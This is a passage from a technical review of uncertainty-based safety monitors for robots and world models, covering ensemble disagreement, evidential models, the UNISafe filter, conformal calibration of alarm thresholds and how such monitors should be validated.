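A linear model shows how this happens. Suppose y = wx plus noise of variance 1, the prior variance of w is 1, and the familiar inputs have an average square of 1. After n examples, uncertainty about w contributes a variance of x²/(n + 1) to the prediction at x. At x = 10, far outside the familiar range, this variance is 10 after nine examples but only 0.1 after 999. The extra examples made the model confident about x = 10, although none of them was near it.

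Li and colleagues tested the argument on a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. They trained only a final linear layer, using features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They used a Laplace approximation to represent the uncertainty about that layer's weights as a Gaussian around their best values. As the training set grew, the Gaussian shrank and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching that of a single model with fixed weights. They call this shrinkage in the distribution over weights "posterior collapse", but it is unrelated to the collapse of latent dimensions in a VAE.

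The second step is the weakest, because unlimited data determine the correct predictions only for inputs that occur in the data. The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = |x| agree on every positive number but give −3 and 3 at x = −3. A flexible network could learn either function from positive inputs alone, so separately trained networks might keep disagreeing about negative ones. A linear layer on fixed features lacks this flexibility, so the experiment is an unusually favourable case for the argument. Deep ensembles may still converge on unfamiliar inputs in practice, since training may well steer all the members towards similar solutions, but this is an empirical question.

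Another reply is that a monitor only has to rank inputs by uncertainty. In the linear example, the variance at x = 10 is always 100 times the variance at x = 1, regardless of the number of examples. A threshold based on held-out familiar inputs would shrink in proportion, so the alarm would still work for any finite training set. Li and colleagues saw detection get worse, but the score they plotted, the highest class probability, combines disagreement with ambiguity. Ambiguity doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so it may have hidden a difference still visible in the disagreement alone.

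It is also debatable whether a safety monitor should flag every novel input. If all members of an ensemble correctly predict that a robot can drive under a black ceiling, their agreement avoids a false alarm. But the members can also agree on an error, such as confidently labelling the giraffe a dog, and the monitor then misses it. Li and colleagues advise particular caution with ensembles when familiar data are plentiful, which is sound advice even if the second step is too strong. A developer who greatly enlarges the training set can't assume that an old test of the alarm still applies.

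### Steering a robot away from what its model does not know

Seo and colleagues designed a filter called UNISafe that also chooses what a robot should do instead of an uncertain action. It treats an imagined step as a failure if a classifier recognises a known hazard or if the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, which a conformal method sets. It then computes a safety value for each state z:

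V(z) = min{ margin(z), highest V(z′) that any action can reach },

where z′ is the next state and the margin is negative in a failure. A negative V means that no sequence of actions can avoid failure. The filter learns these values from imagined sequences of up to 20 steps for the car and 30 for a robot arm. At run time, it looks one step ahead from the latest camera images and replaces the proposed action if the disagreement is too high or the safety value too low.

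The filter scores a state and action together because an imagined state can look normal after an impossible transition. In one example, the world model imagined the car entering an area absent from its training data, then jumping back to a safe position. The final image looked ordinary even though the jump was impossible, which explains why the density of the state alone missed so many unsafe states in the car test.

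In a second simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The world model learned from 3,000 safe and unsafe attempts. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions. LatentSafe, the main baseline, avoids only known hazards.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
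| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Learned from successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with predicted noise variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe with variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Using disagreement as the uncertainty measure halved the failure rate compared with no filter and gave the highest success rate. Using the variance of the means led to slightly fewer failures but left 28% of attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues attribute this caution to the fact that the variance doesn't separate noise from the model's lack of knowledge. When they varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks, the robot failed 52% of the time without a filter, 49% with LatentSafe and 22% with UNISafe.

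The third task used a real robot arm and a Jenga tower. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had previously made the tower collapse. It collapsed again in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that UNISafe prevents failures, but it doesn't show how often UNISafe raises false alarms, because every sequence needed an intervention.

A further experiment with the car shows that disagreement helps when the training data lack examples of the hazard. Seo and colleagues added random drives, some of which hit the obstacle, to 1,000 expert drives that avoided it. With no random drives, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe ones) was 0.84 for UNISafe and 0.50, or chance, for LatentSafe. With 500 or more random drives, both reached 0.97. The added drives covered the hazard itself, unlike the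 extra familiar data in the argument by Li and colleagues, so disagreement became less useful only because the filter had already learned to recognize the hazard.

In other settings, a model's uncertainty may have little to do with danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports that penalising plans for uncertainty in the model's predictions raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. The correlation between that uncertainty and actual risk was below 0.15. Alternatives based on the measured distance to obstacles, the time to collision or a model trained on past collisions reduced the rate to between 1% and 14%. A world model's predictions can be very precise for a crash into a wall but uncertain for an empty room. UNISafe partly allows for this because it also checks for known hazards.

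### When disagreement fades but the error grows

When a robot plans many steps ahead, its world model bases each prediction on its earlier ones, so errors build up. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement between the networks in an ensemble reveals these errors. They used four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. For each task, they trained the world model five times, each time with an ensemble of five networks.

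They then imagined sequences of 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. To measure the real error, they decoded the imagined body positions and compared them with a simulator that carried out the same actions. From familiar states, disagreement stayed low throughout while the error grew. From unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the familiar level, while the error again grew. Results were similar for Gaussian and categorical latent states.

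Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region of latent space that the model's predictions drift towards. Suppose familiar states lie near 0 and the real system stays at 8, but the world model halves the imagined position at every step. The imagined positions are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, so the error grows from 0 to 7.5 in four steps. If the ensemble members' predictions differ by a tenth of the imagined position, their disagreement falls from 0.8 to 0.05 over the same steps. Each member's predictions have low uncertainty near 0, and none of the members can detect that the real system is elsewhere.

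The evidence for the attractor is a set of two-dimensional plots in which imagined sequences from unfamiliar states joined the paths that sequences from familiar states usually follow. Berger and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. In a similar plot for an ensemble that predicts body positions and speeds without a latent space, the predictions instead became unstable and the uncertainty stayed high.

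The fall in disagreement may also look larger than it is. Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states by taking those with the highest disagreement, so the starting values were high by selection, and some would fall by chance alone. This selection doesn't affect the result for familiar states, where the error grew without any rise in disagreement.

The model also overestimated the rewards of its imagined futures, probably because the familiar regions contained mostly successful behaviour. A planner could therefore choose an unrealistic future for its high predicted reward without triggering an alarm based on ensemble disagreement.

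These results are consistent with the success of UNISafe, which looks one step ahead at run time and starts again from new camera images at each decision. Berger and colleagues also found disagreement informative over a single step, and their predictions stayed accurate from familiar states when each step started from a real observation. The risk is in UNISafe's training, which uses sequences of 20 or 30 imagined steps. Its safety value offers some protection because it takes a minimum over time, so one step with high disagreement lowers the value of the states that lead to it, even if the disagreement then fades. But if the error builds up gradually and disagreement never exceeds the threshold, the filter will miss it. The evidence therefore supports using disagreement to check the next action, but not to certify a long imagined plan.

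Liu and colleagues partly allow for changes along the sequence by comparing disagreement at each imagined step with its usual level at that step. They discard a sequence if too many of its steps are unusually uncertain, and they also reward the agent for exploring uncertain states. In a driving simulator, their agent covered 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was also higher (3,064 compared with 2,449), but about the same per metre. A threshold relative to other imagined sequences still can't reveal an error they all share.

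### Evidential world models

Evidential deep learning aims to get both kinds of uncertainty from one network in a single pass, which avoids the cost of an ensemble, as *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The network estimates how much evidence supports each possible outcome. In LucidWM, the version that Wen and colleagues developed for world models, the doubt about a prediction is

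u = 2 / (2 + S),

where S is the total evidence. For two outcomes, evidence of 99 for each gives a 50/50 prediction with a doubt of 0.01. No evidence for either also gives 50/50, but with a doubt of 1. These two cases correspond to the blurred sign and the conflicting models in the ensemble example.

During training, a penalty pushes the evidence towards zero, while the prediction loss keeps it higher for state-action pairs the agent has experienced. As with a VAE's σ, neither term acts directly on unfamiliar inputs, so only experiments can show whether uncertainty rises there.

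*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that evidential uncertainty detected unfamiliar states much better than ensembles or flows in a simulated car-navigation task. Wen and colleagues provide a broader comparison. The table gives four world models' AUROC for recognising the newly opened room.

| World model | Entropy of one prediction | Ensemble of small networks | Evidential output added afterwards | LucidWM |
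|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| EMERALD | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| OC-STORM | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

LucidWM did best with every world model. An evidential output added to an already trained model was about as unreliable as the ensemble, so the benefit seems to come from training the whole world model to track evidence. A developer can't get it by adding a component to an existing system.

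LucidWM also addresses fading disagreement by multiplying trust along an imagined sequence, where the trust in each step is roughly 1 − u. If one step has a trust of 0.2, the multiplied trust of every later step is at most 0.2, even if those steps look familiar. Wen and colleagues tested this by discarding the least trusted fifth of imagined steps. On the cheetah task, ranking steps by multiplied trust removed 32% of the prediction error, compared with 19% when ranking them by each step's doubt alone. Much of this gain comes from depth, since later steps tend to be less accurate. Across three tasks, simply discarding the latest steps worked about as well. Trust added information mainly among steps at the same depth, where using it removed up to 23% of the error.

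In a test of LucidWM as an alarm, the agent turned back whenever its uncertainty stayed above a threshold for three frames. In two altered mazes, 143 of the 145 alarms occurred inside a changed room. In one run, turning back from a repainted room cut the journey to the goal from 362 steps to 190. However, the repainted walls were harmless, and turning back helped only because the room happened to be a dead end.

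## What conformal methods guarantee and what they leave open

Ensemble disagreement, posterior width and Mahalanobis distance all need a threshold before they can trigger an alarm. Conformal calibration sets that threshold from the ranks of scores on held-out acceptable inputs, with a proven limit on the false-alarm rate. The limit holds regardless of the quality of the model or the score, but it depends on premise 5, that the held-out inputs resemble the acceptable inputs the monitor will receive in use.

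### Setting the threshold

Monitors mostly use split conformal calibration, in which the developer divides the acceptable data into two parts.

1. Train the model on one part and fix the formula for the score.
2. Compute the scores of the n inputs in the other part, the calibration set.
3. Choose a target false-alarm rate α, and let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Use the kth smallest calibration score as the threshold, and flag any new input that scores higher.

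With 99 calibration scores and a 5% target, k = 0.95 × 100 = 95. The threshold is the 95th smallest score, and four calibration scores lie above it.

The proof needs one property, exchangeability, which means that the n calibration inputs and the new input are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same source have this property. Suppose that the new input is acceptable and that no two scores are equal. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all n + 1 scores. The monitor flags it only if at least k calibration scores are lower, so its rank must be k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, and therefore

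P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

In the example, the monitor flags ranks 96 to 100. These are five of the 100 equally likely ranks, so the probability of a flag is exactly 5%. Ties can only lower it.

A stricter target needs a larger calibration set because k can't exceed n. A 5% target requires at least 19 calibration scores, a 1% target at least 99, and a 0.1% target at least 999.

### How far one calibration set can be off

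The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has only one. If its scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for as long as the monitor runs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses a known result to describe this variation. For scores without ties, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 scores and a 5% target, this is Beta(5, 95).

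| Calibration scores | True false-alarm rate in the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|
| 19 | 0.3% to 14.6% |
| 99 | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 999 | 3.9% to 6.2% |

With 99 scores, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% in about 44% of calibration sets. A developer who wants more assurance can raise the threshold from the 95th smallest score to the 98th, which keeps the true rate at or below 5% in about 96% of calibration sets. The average false-alarm rate then falls to 2%, but the monitor misses more hazards.

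### A valid alarm that detects nothing

A monitor that uses a random number as its score, regardless of the input, still has a 5% false-alarm rate, because the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable and the proof applies. But hazardous inputs get random numbers too, so the monitor also flags only 5% of hazards. The same happens when the score is σ and only tiny, irrelevant variations in it remain after posterior collapse. If hazards tend to score lower than safe inputs, the monitor can catch fewer than 5% of them and still meet its false-alarm target.

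Conformal calibration is therefore used with latent scores or ensembles, not in place of them. Bates and colleagues describe conformal methods as "statistical wrappers", and UNISafe, for example, applies one to ensemble disagreement. The calibration limits false alarms, but how many hazards the monitor catches depends on the underlying score.

*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), an early study of a simulated car, shows how much detection depends on the choice of score. Its monitor calibrated the average KL divergence between the latent posteriors and the prior, taken over either all latent dimensions or five selected ones. The researchers compared the two averages using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. In three pairs of detectors with matching VAE settings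 and the same calibration method, using only the selected dimensions raised F1 from 86% to 96%, from 69% to 85% and from 90% to 95%. However, the researchers had selected dimensions that responded to rain and brightness, two of the changes on which they then tested the monitor.

A low false-alarm rate also doesn't mean that most alarms are real. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are hazardous and a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate catches all 10, it also raises about 500 false alarms. Bates and colleagues show how to limit the share of false alarms among all alarms when a system can judge inputs in batches. Their method gives each input a conformal p-value,

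p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs. It finds the largest i for which the ith smallest p-value is at most iα/m, and flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. On average, at most a fraction α of the flagged inputs are acceptable. However, with 99 calibration scores the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so for a batch of 1,000 and α = 5%, the procedure flags either no inputs or at least 200. To flag as few as ten, a developer would need at least 1,999 calibration scores.

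### Correlated video frames

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so they aren't exchangeable with frames from another drive. A calibration set of 2,000 frames from ten drives may contain little more information about a new drive than one score from each drive would.

One response is to test a sequence of frames with a martingale. Its value starts at 1, and each new p-value p multiplies it by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the value by 5, while one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If the p-values are uniform and independent, the multiplier averages 1, so the value isn't expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. Starting from 1, two successive p-values of 0.01 would raise the value to 25 and trigger an alarm set at 20.

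This response replaces one assumption with another, because correlated frames produce correlated p-values. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) acknowledges that the martingale would keep growing on ordinary video. One of its detectors therefore uses a short sliding window and treats the frames inside it as exchangeable. The β-VAE study does the same with a 20-frame window, for a car that always moves at 0.5 metres per second.

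Cai and Koutsoukos's other detector takes several samples from a VAE's posterior for a single frame, decodes each, and turns the reconstruction errors into p-values. It treats these p-values as independent, but they all depend on the same frame. If a familiar frame is slightly hard to reconstruct, all its p-values will be low. Ten p-values of 0.1 would multiply the stake by about 98, although one ordinary frame in ten has a p-value that low. In one of their ordinary drives, a badly reconstructed speed-limit sign raised the score in this way.

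The detector nevertheless worked well in Cai and Koutsoukos's simulator. They trained a braking system in light rain, used 2,040 images for calibration, and tested 200 drives. The VAE detector raised false alarms in either none or two of the 108 drives with familiar weather, depending on its settings. It detected all 92 drives with heavier rain, with an average delay of less than a second. These results don't confirm the conformal bound, because the final alarm used a running total of the martingale's logarithm, and they chose the alarm threshold by searching for a short delay, apparently on the same drives.

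They also tested attacks that used lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car. Their monitor flagged all 105 attacked drives, of which 69 ended in a crash. It detected the unfamiliar lines but could not predict which ones would cause a crash.

Even when test inputs are independent, combining their p-values can produce too many false alarms if they share a calibration set, because an unlucky set makes all the p-values too small at once. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% and three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, the actual rate approaches 20.5% as the samples grow.

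### Repeated tests over an episode

A monitor that checks a robot at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, 30 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm in 79% of successful runs. Correlation between steps usually reduces this figure, but bounding the rate at each step doesn't guarantee that the rate for the whole run stays within 5%.

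The remedy is to calibrate on whole runs. The developer records 99 successful runs, takes the highest score in each, and uses the 95th smallest of these maxima as the threshold. The earlier proof applies with runs in place of inputs, so at most 5% of new successful runs will trigger any alarm. Frames within a run can be correlated in any way, but the runs must be exchangeable, which requires similar tasks, starting conditions and durations. Each run provides only one calibration score, however many frames it contains.

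If successful runs normally score higher at certain moments, such as when a gripper closes, a constant threshold high enough for those moments is higher than necessary at others. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use a threshold that changes over time. They compute the average score at each step from one set of successful runs. For each run in a second successful set, they find the largest deviation above that average, usually after scaling it by the normal variation at each step. A conformal quantile of these maxima determines how far above the average the threshold is at every step, and the monitor flags a failure if the robot's score ever exceeds the threshold.

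One study compared nine scores at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The best score for each condition had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% and a balanced accuracy of 76% would catch 57% of failures. These averages are somewhat optimistic because a developer has to choose a score before seeing the results.

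The bound doesn't limit how late an alarm comes, either. One score, which measures disagreement between consecutive plans, usually detected simulated failures only after a typical successful run would have ended. Most of the learned scores were faster.

Seligmann and colleagues also used conformal bands to set the thresholds for their two robot checks. With 20 calibration runs and a 5% target, k is 20, so each threshold has to be the highest of the 20 scores. This is why a single unusual success mattered so much. If each check has a 5% bound, the bound for the pair is weaker, at 10%.

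### When deployment differs from calibration

Suppose acceptable inputs have standard Gaussian scores during calibration, so a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms. If rain then increases all their scores by 1, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. A shift that lowers every score is harder to notice, because false alarms become rarer while the monitor misses more hazards.

Weighted conformal calibration corrects for a known shift by giving more weight to calibration inputs that are more common in deployment than in the calibration set. If 80% of the calibration images show daytime and 20% show night, but the car will drive equally often in both, each day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each night image 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the scores. This restores the bound if the weights are correct and every deployment condition appears in the calibration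 data. No weight can correct for snow if the calibration set has no snow. The correct weight is the ratio of an input's density in deployment to its density in calibration, and a developer rarely knows the density of future inputs.

Adaptive methods instead adjust the threshold during use. For a 5% target, the monitor might raise the threshold by 0.95 of a small step after each false alarm and lower it by 0.05 of a step after each acceptable input it passes. The adjustments balance when the monitor flags 5% of acceptable inputs. This controls only the long-run average false-alarm rate, and a person has to identify which alarms were false. If the monitor adjusted for all alarms, its threshold would rise during a lasting hazard until it missed most of the hazardous inputs.

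Xu and colleagues found that the effect of a shift varied between experiments. In simulation, a band calibrated under normal conditions still worked after they moved the camera by 10 centimetres. On real robots, they either crumpled the towel to be folded and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the usual cleaning towel with a green one. Bands calibrated under normal conditions then sometimes flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. Calibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but a developer has to foresee the setting and collect those runs. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged successes were so slow and jerky that they should perhaps count as failures.

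An easier alternative is to create shifts deliberately. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that learns from the internal features of robot policies in successful and failed runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) extends it with runs that have distracting objects added or the instruction reworded, and uses these runs to train the detector, calibrate its threshold, or both. The table gives F1 scores for detecting failures under further shifts.

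| Robot policy | Always predict failure | *SAFE* | Altered runs in calibration | Altered runs in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| π0, real | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Altered runs helped in every row, but mostly by improving the score, since adding them to calibration alone changed F1 little. For π0 on the real robot, always predicting failure beat every detector. The figures also average over nine target false-alarm rates, from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9, and few safety monitors could tolerate most of them. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an area under the curve, but they compute it from only these nine settings, so values below 0.5 need not mean a reversed ranking.

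The method does not assume that altered and original runs are exchangeable, so it extends the conformal bound to deployment only if the mixture of runs resembles what the robot will encounter. Developers can't verify that resemblance for situations they did not imagine.

### Averages that hide a subgroup

False alarms can concentrate in one group, as they did in the harmless Swahili conversations. If 90% of acceptable images show daytime and the monitor flags 2% of those but 32% of the night images, its overall false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. This rate satisfies the bound even though the false alarms make the car almost unusable at night.

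Group-conditional methods calibrate a separate threshold for each group, so the guarantee holds within each one. The developer has to name the groups in advance, the monitor has to identify each input's group at run time, and every group needs enough calibration data. A 1% target with 50 groups requires at least 4,950 acceptable examples (99 per group), and many more for a stable false-alarm rate. Errors can still concentrate in a smaller group that nobody named, such as wet roads at night.

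Dividing the data further can't provide a 5% guarantee for each image. Once the threshold is fixed, a deterministic monitor either always flags a given image or never does, so a 5% rate only makes sense for a group of images.

### Calibrating on labelled hazards

Conformal calibration can limit misses instead of false alarms if the developer has examples of the hazard. With 99 hazardous inputs and a 5% target, the threshold is their fifth-lowest score, and the monitor flags anything at or above it. A new hazard that is exchangeable with the examples has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed. But if all 99 examples are collisions with parked cars, the bound doesn't apply to a fallen tree.

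Limiting the miss rate does not limit false alarms. A random score would meet the 5% miss target by flagging 95% of all cases. To keep both error rates at 5% with a single threshold, the score must separate safe and unsafe cases well. If the scores in each group are Gaussian with equal spread, the two means must be at least 3.3 standard deviations apart.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) applies this kind of calibration to a latent safety filter. A user supplies an image of what the robot must avoid, such as objects in a forbidden part of a table. A trained network measures how similar the current latent state is to that image. Developers label pairs of images as similar or not, then use the similar pairs to set a threshold that limits how often similar pairs score as dissimilar.

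In a simulated car task, the target for overlooked pairs was 0.5%. But the filter also has to predict whether the car can still avoid the forbidden state, using a learned safety value like UNISafe's. Agrawal and colleagues apply the similarity threshold directly to this value and acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover it. Their results suggest that this adds more error than the small amount they assume. Their published rates are consistent only if the "positive" class is safe states, in which case the filter classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe and 3.4% of safe states as unsafe. When they measured similarity with the world model's original latent vectors, the filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe.

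The filter was still useful in practice. When the simulated car started from a state where safety was possible, the filter kept it safe 92.4% of the time. In 30 replayed sweeping movements on a real robot arm, objects broke the limit on closeness to the forbidden arrangement less than 2% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues note that the method handles only forbidden images like those in the world model's training data.

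Labels can also help calibrate a probability of safety. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, predicted from camera images whether a simulated racing car would stay on its track and whether a pole balanced on a cart would stay upright. They grouped cases with similar predicted probabilities and repeatedly drew random samples from each group. For each sample, they measured the gap between the average prediction and the share of cases that were safe. A conformal quantile of these gaps bounds the gap in a further sample with 95% probability. The bounds averaged 0.022 for the car and 0.0041 for the pole.

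These small errors apply to group averages. If half the cases in a group have a 60% chance of staying safe and the rest have a 100% chance, predicting 80% for all is perfectly calibrated. The bound also applies to new samples from the same fixed dataset, not to drives under new conditions.

The accuracy of predicted risks also depends on the proportion of cases that are unsafe. Mao and colleagues balanced their training and test data so that half the cases were unsafe. If a developer calibrates on such data but only 1% of cases in deployment are unsafe, a predicted risk of 80% corresponds to an actual risk of about 4%.

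Mao and colleagues also tried to judge safety from a VAE's latent vectors without first decoding them into images. This worked particularly badly, which they attribute to the vectors having lost too much information about safety. Calibration could have made the resulting probabilities match observed frequencies on average, but it could not have recovered that information.

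## The validation a safety monitor would need

Conformal calibration can limit a monitor's false alarms, but it doesn't show that the monitor catches any hazards. That evidence has to come from tests. The tests described here go roughly from least to most demanding, and there is little point in running the later ones while a monitor still fails an earlier one.

### Naming the hazard and the fallback

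The developer should first write down which events the monitor has to catch and how the system will respond when the monitor raises an alarm. Researchers sometimes skip this step. Hodge and colleagues observe that some papers judge a detector's safety in operation by how accurately it recognises unfamiliar data, and so "conflate safe/unsafe with ID/OoD", where ID means in-distribution and OoD means out-of-distribution.

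*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assessing robots, lists what a developer should specify for each monitored condition: the assumption or constraint being checked, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event.

The time available to respond can rule out a monitor before anyone collects data. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the camera first shows an obstacle at 60 metres, the system has 20 metres, or one second, to detect it and start braking. A monitor that waits for five unusual frames at ten frames per second uses half of that second. If the fallback is a remote operator who needs eight seconds to take over, the combination is unsafe however accurate the monitor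 is.

The choice of hazard also determines which cases count as correct alarms. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of runway detection for landing aircraft, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a monitor might detect: operation outside the conditions the system was designed for, input that differs from the training data, and a likely error by the model. They argue that developers should test any score based on a model's internal features against the model's errors, because unusual features can come from an unusual input or from the model's misreading of an ordinary one.

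### Rare hazards and the false-alarm rate

The error rates a monitor needs depend on how rare the hazard is. Suppose one input in 10,000 is hazardous and the monitor catches 95% of hazards. In a million inputs, it would catch 95 of the 100 hazards.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
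| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, an operator would have to dismiss more than 500 false alarms for each real one. Catching every hazard instead of 95% of them would barely change this ratio, because nearly all the alarms come from acceptable inputs. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

Whether a 0.1% false-alarm rate is low enough depends on the fallback that an alarm triggers. Ten unnecessary brief slowdowns for every real hazard are acceptable, but ten unnecessary emergency stops on a motorway would create new hazards.

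Many experiments report the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, but a monitor for rare hazards can seldom tolerate that many false alarms. The AUROC is not much help either, because a small difference in AUROC can correspond to a large difference in the false-alarm rate. If hazardous and acceptable scores are both Gaussian with equal spread, catching 95% of hazards takes an AUROC of about 0.99 at a 5% false-alarm rate and about 0.9996 at a 0.1% rate. Developers should therefore measure the miss rate at the false-alarm rate they intend to use.

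### Checking that the score responds to the input

A latent score should next pass some checks that take little effort and need no examples of the hazard. The developer can check the latent means by counting active units and running the swap test. To check the posterior's width, the developer can damage acceptable inputs in steps and record the score at each step. The standard VAE failed this test on chest X-rays.

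Dario and colleagues tested two monitors for a small runway detector. One monitor flags an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The other flags an image if the detector's internal features fall outside the ranges seen in correct detections. They applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths to 2,212 synthetic landing images. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or marked it inaccurately. Their results give the following shares of all images for small, medium and large corruptions.

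| Corruption | Detector errors | Flagged by image properties | Flagged by internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Gaussian noise | 32%, 60%, 82% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 15%, 18%, 13% |
| Defocus blur | 25%, 42%, 62% | 34%, 100%, 100% | 14%, 21%, 28% |
| Frosted blur | 27%, 39%, 41% | 20%, 19%, 72% | 14%, 17%, 19% |
| Fog | 24%, 26%, 29% | 40%, 79%, 95% | 13%, 14%, 17% |

The internal-feature monitor fails on noise, flagging fewer images as the share with errors rose from 60% to 82%. The image-property monitor reacts strongly to noise, but it did not respond when frosted blur went from small to medium and errors rose from 27% to 39%. In heavy fog it flagged 95% of images, although the detector was still right on 71% of them. Rejecting fog is defensible here because Dario and colleagues specify clear weather as a design condition. A developer who tested only heavy noise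 would have concluded that the image-property monitor was perfect.

It is reasonable to require that the score rise with the severity of the damage for most individual images, and that the share of flagged images rise wherever the error rate does. Passing this test shows only that the score responds to known kinds of damage, but the test is worth running first because a score that doesn't respond to heavy noise is unlikely to respond to anything subtler.

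### Fixing the direction and the threshold before testing

The developer then has to decide whether high or low scores mean danger, and where to set the threshold, without looking at the test results. Toxic messages can lie closer to the reference data than harmless ones, so a score that treats distance as danger can have an AUROC below 0.5. Reversing the score after seeing that result would make even a useless score look informative. With 20 hazardous and 20 acceptable test cases, a random score's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Choosing the better direction after the test raises the average to 0.57. Doing this for ten unrelated random scores and keeping the best raises it to about 0.67.

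The same problem arises when developers choose a network layer, a set of latent dimensions or a time window based on test results. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) monitored OpenVLA, a robot policy with seven billion parameters. They trained a logistic classifier on the policy's internal features to recognise the last few steps before a failure. They had no documented rule for choosing among three layers, so they reported all three, with AUROCs of 0.952, 0.801 and 0.972.

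Mahato and Ren also found that a monitor can rank steps very well and still interrupt too often. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on runs with unaltered images. With the best layer, warnings were active during only 2.63% of steps in those runs, but a new warning began 3.32 times per run on average. OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 unaltered runs in the main experiment, so some of these warnings may have been justified. Even so, few users would accept a robot that stopped about three times per task. Mahato and Ren counted the warnings on the same runs they used to set the threshold, and present the count as a calibration check, not an estimate of the false-alarm rate on new runs.

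Calibrating a conformal threshold on whole runs would limit such interruptions in successful runs. After that, the developer has to keep the threshold fixed. If the monitor fails and the developer adjusts it, the next test needs new data.

### Holding out whole kinds of hazard

Splitting frames at random puts near-copies of the test images into the training set. Dario and colleagues avoid this by keeping all images of a runway in the same set, with 22 runways for training, five for validation and another 79 for testing. This tests whether the system works at a new airport, but not whether the monitor detects a new kind of hazard. To test that, the developer has to leave every example of one kind of hazard out of training, as Feng and colleagues did with seven kinds of misbehaviour by language models.

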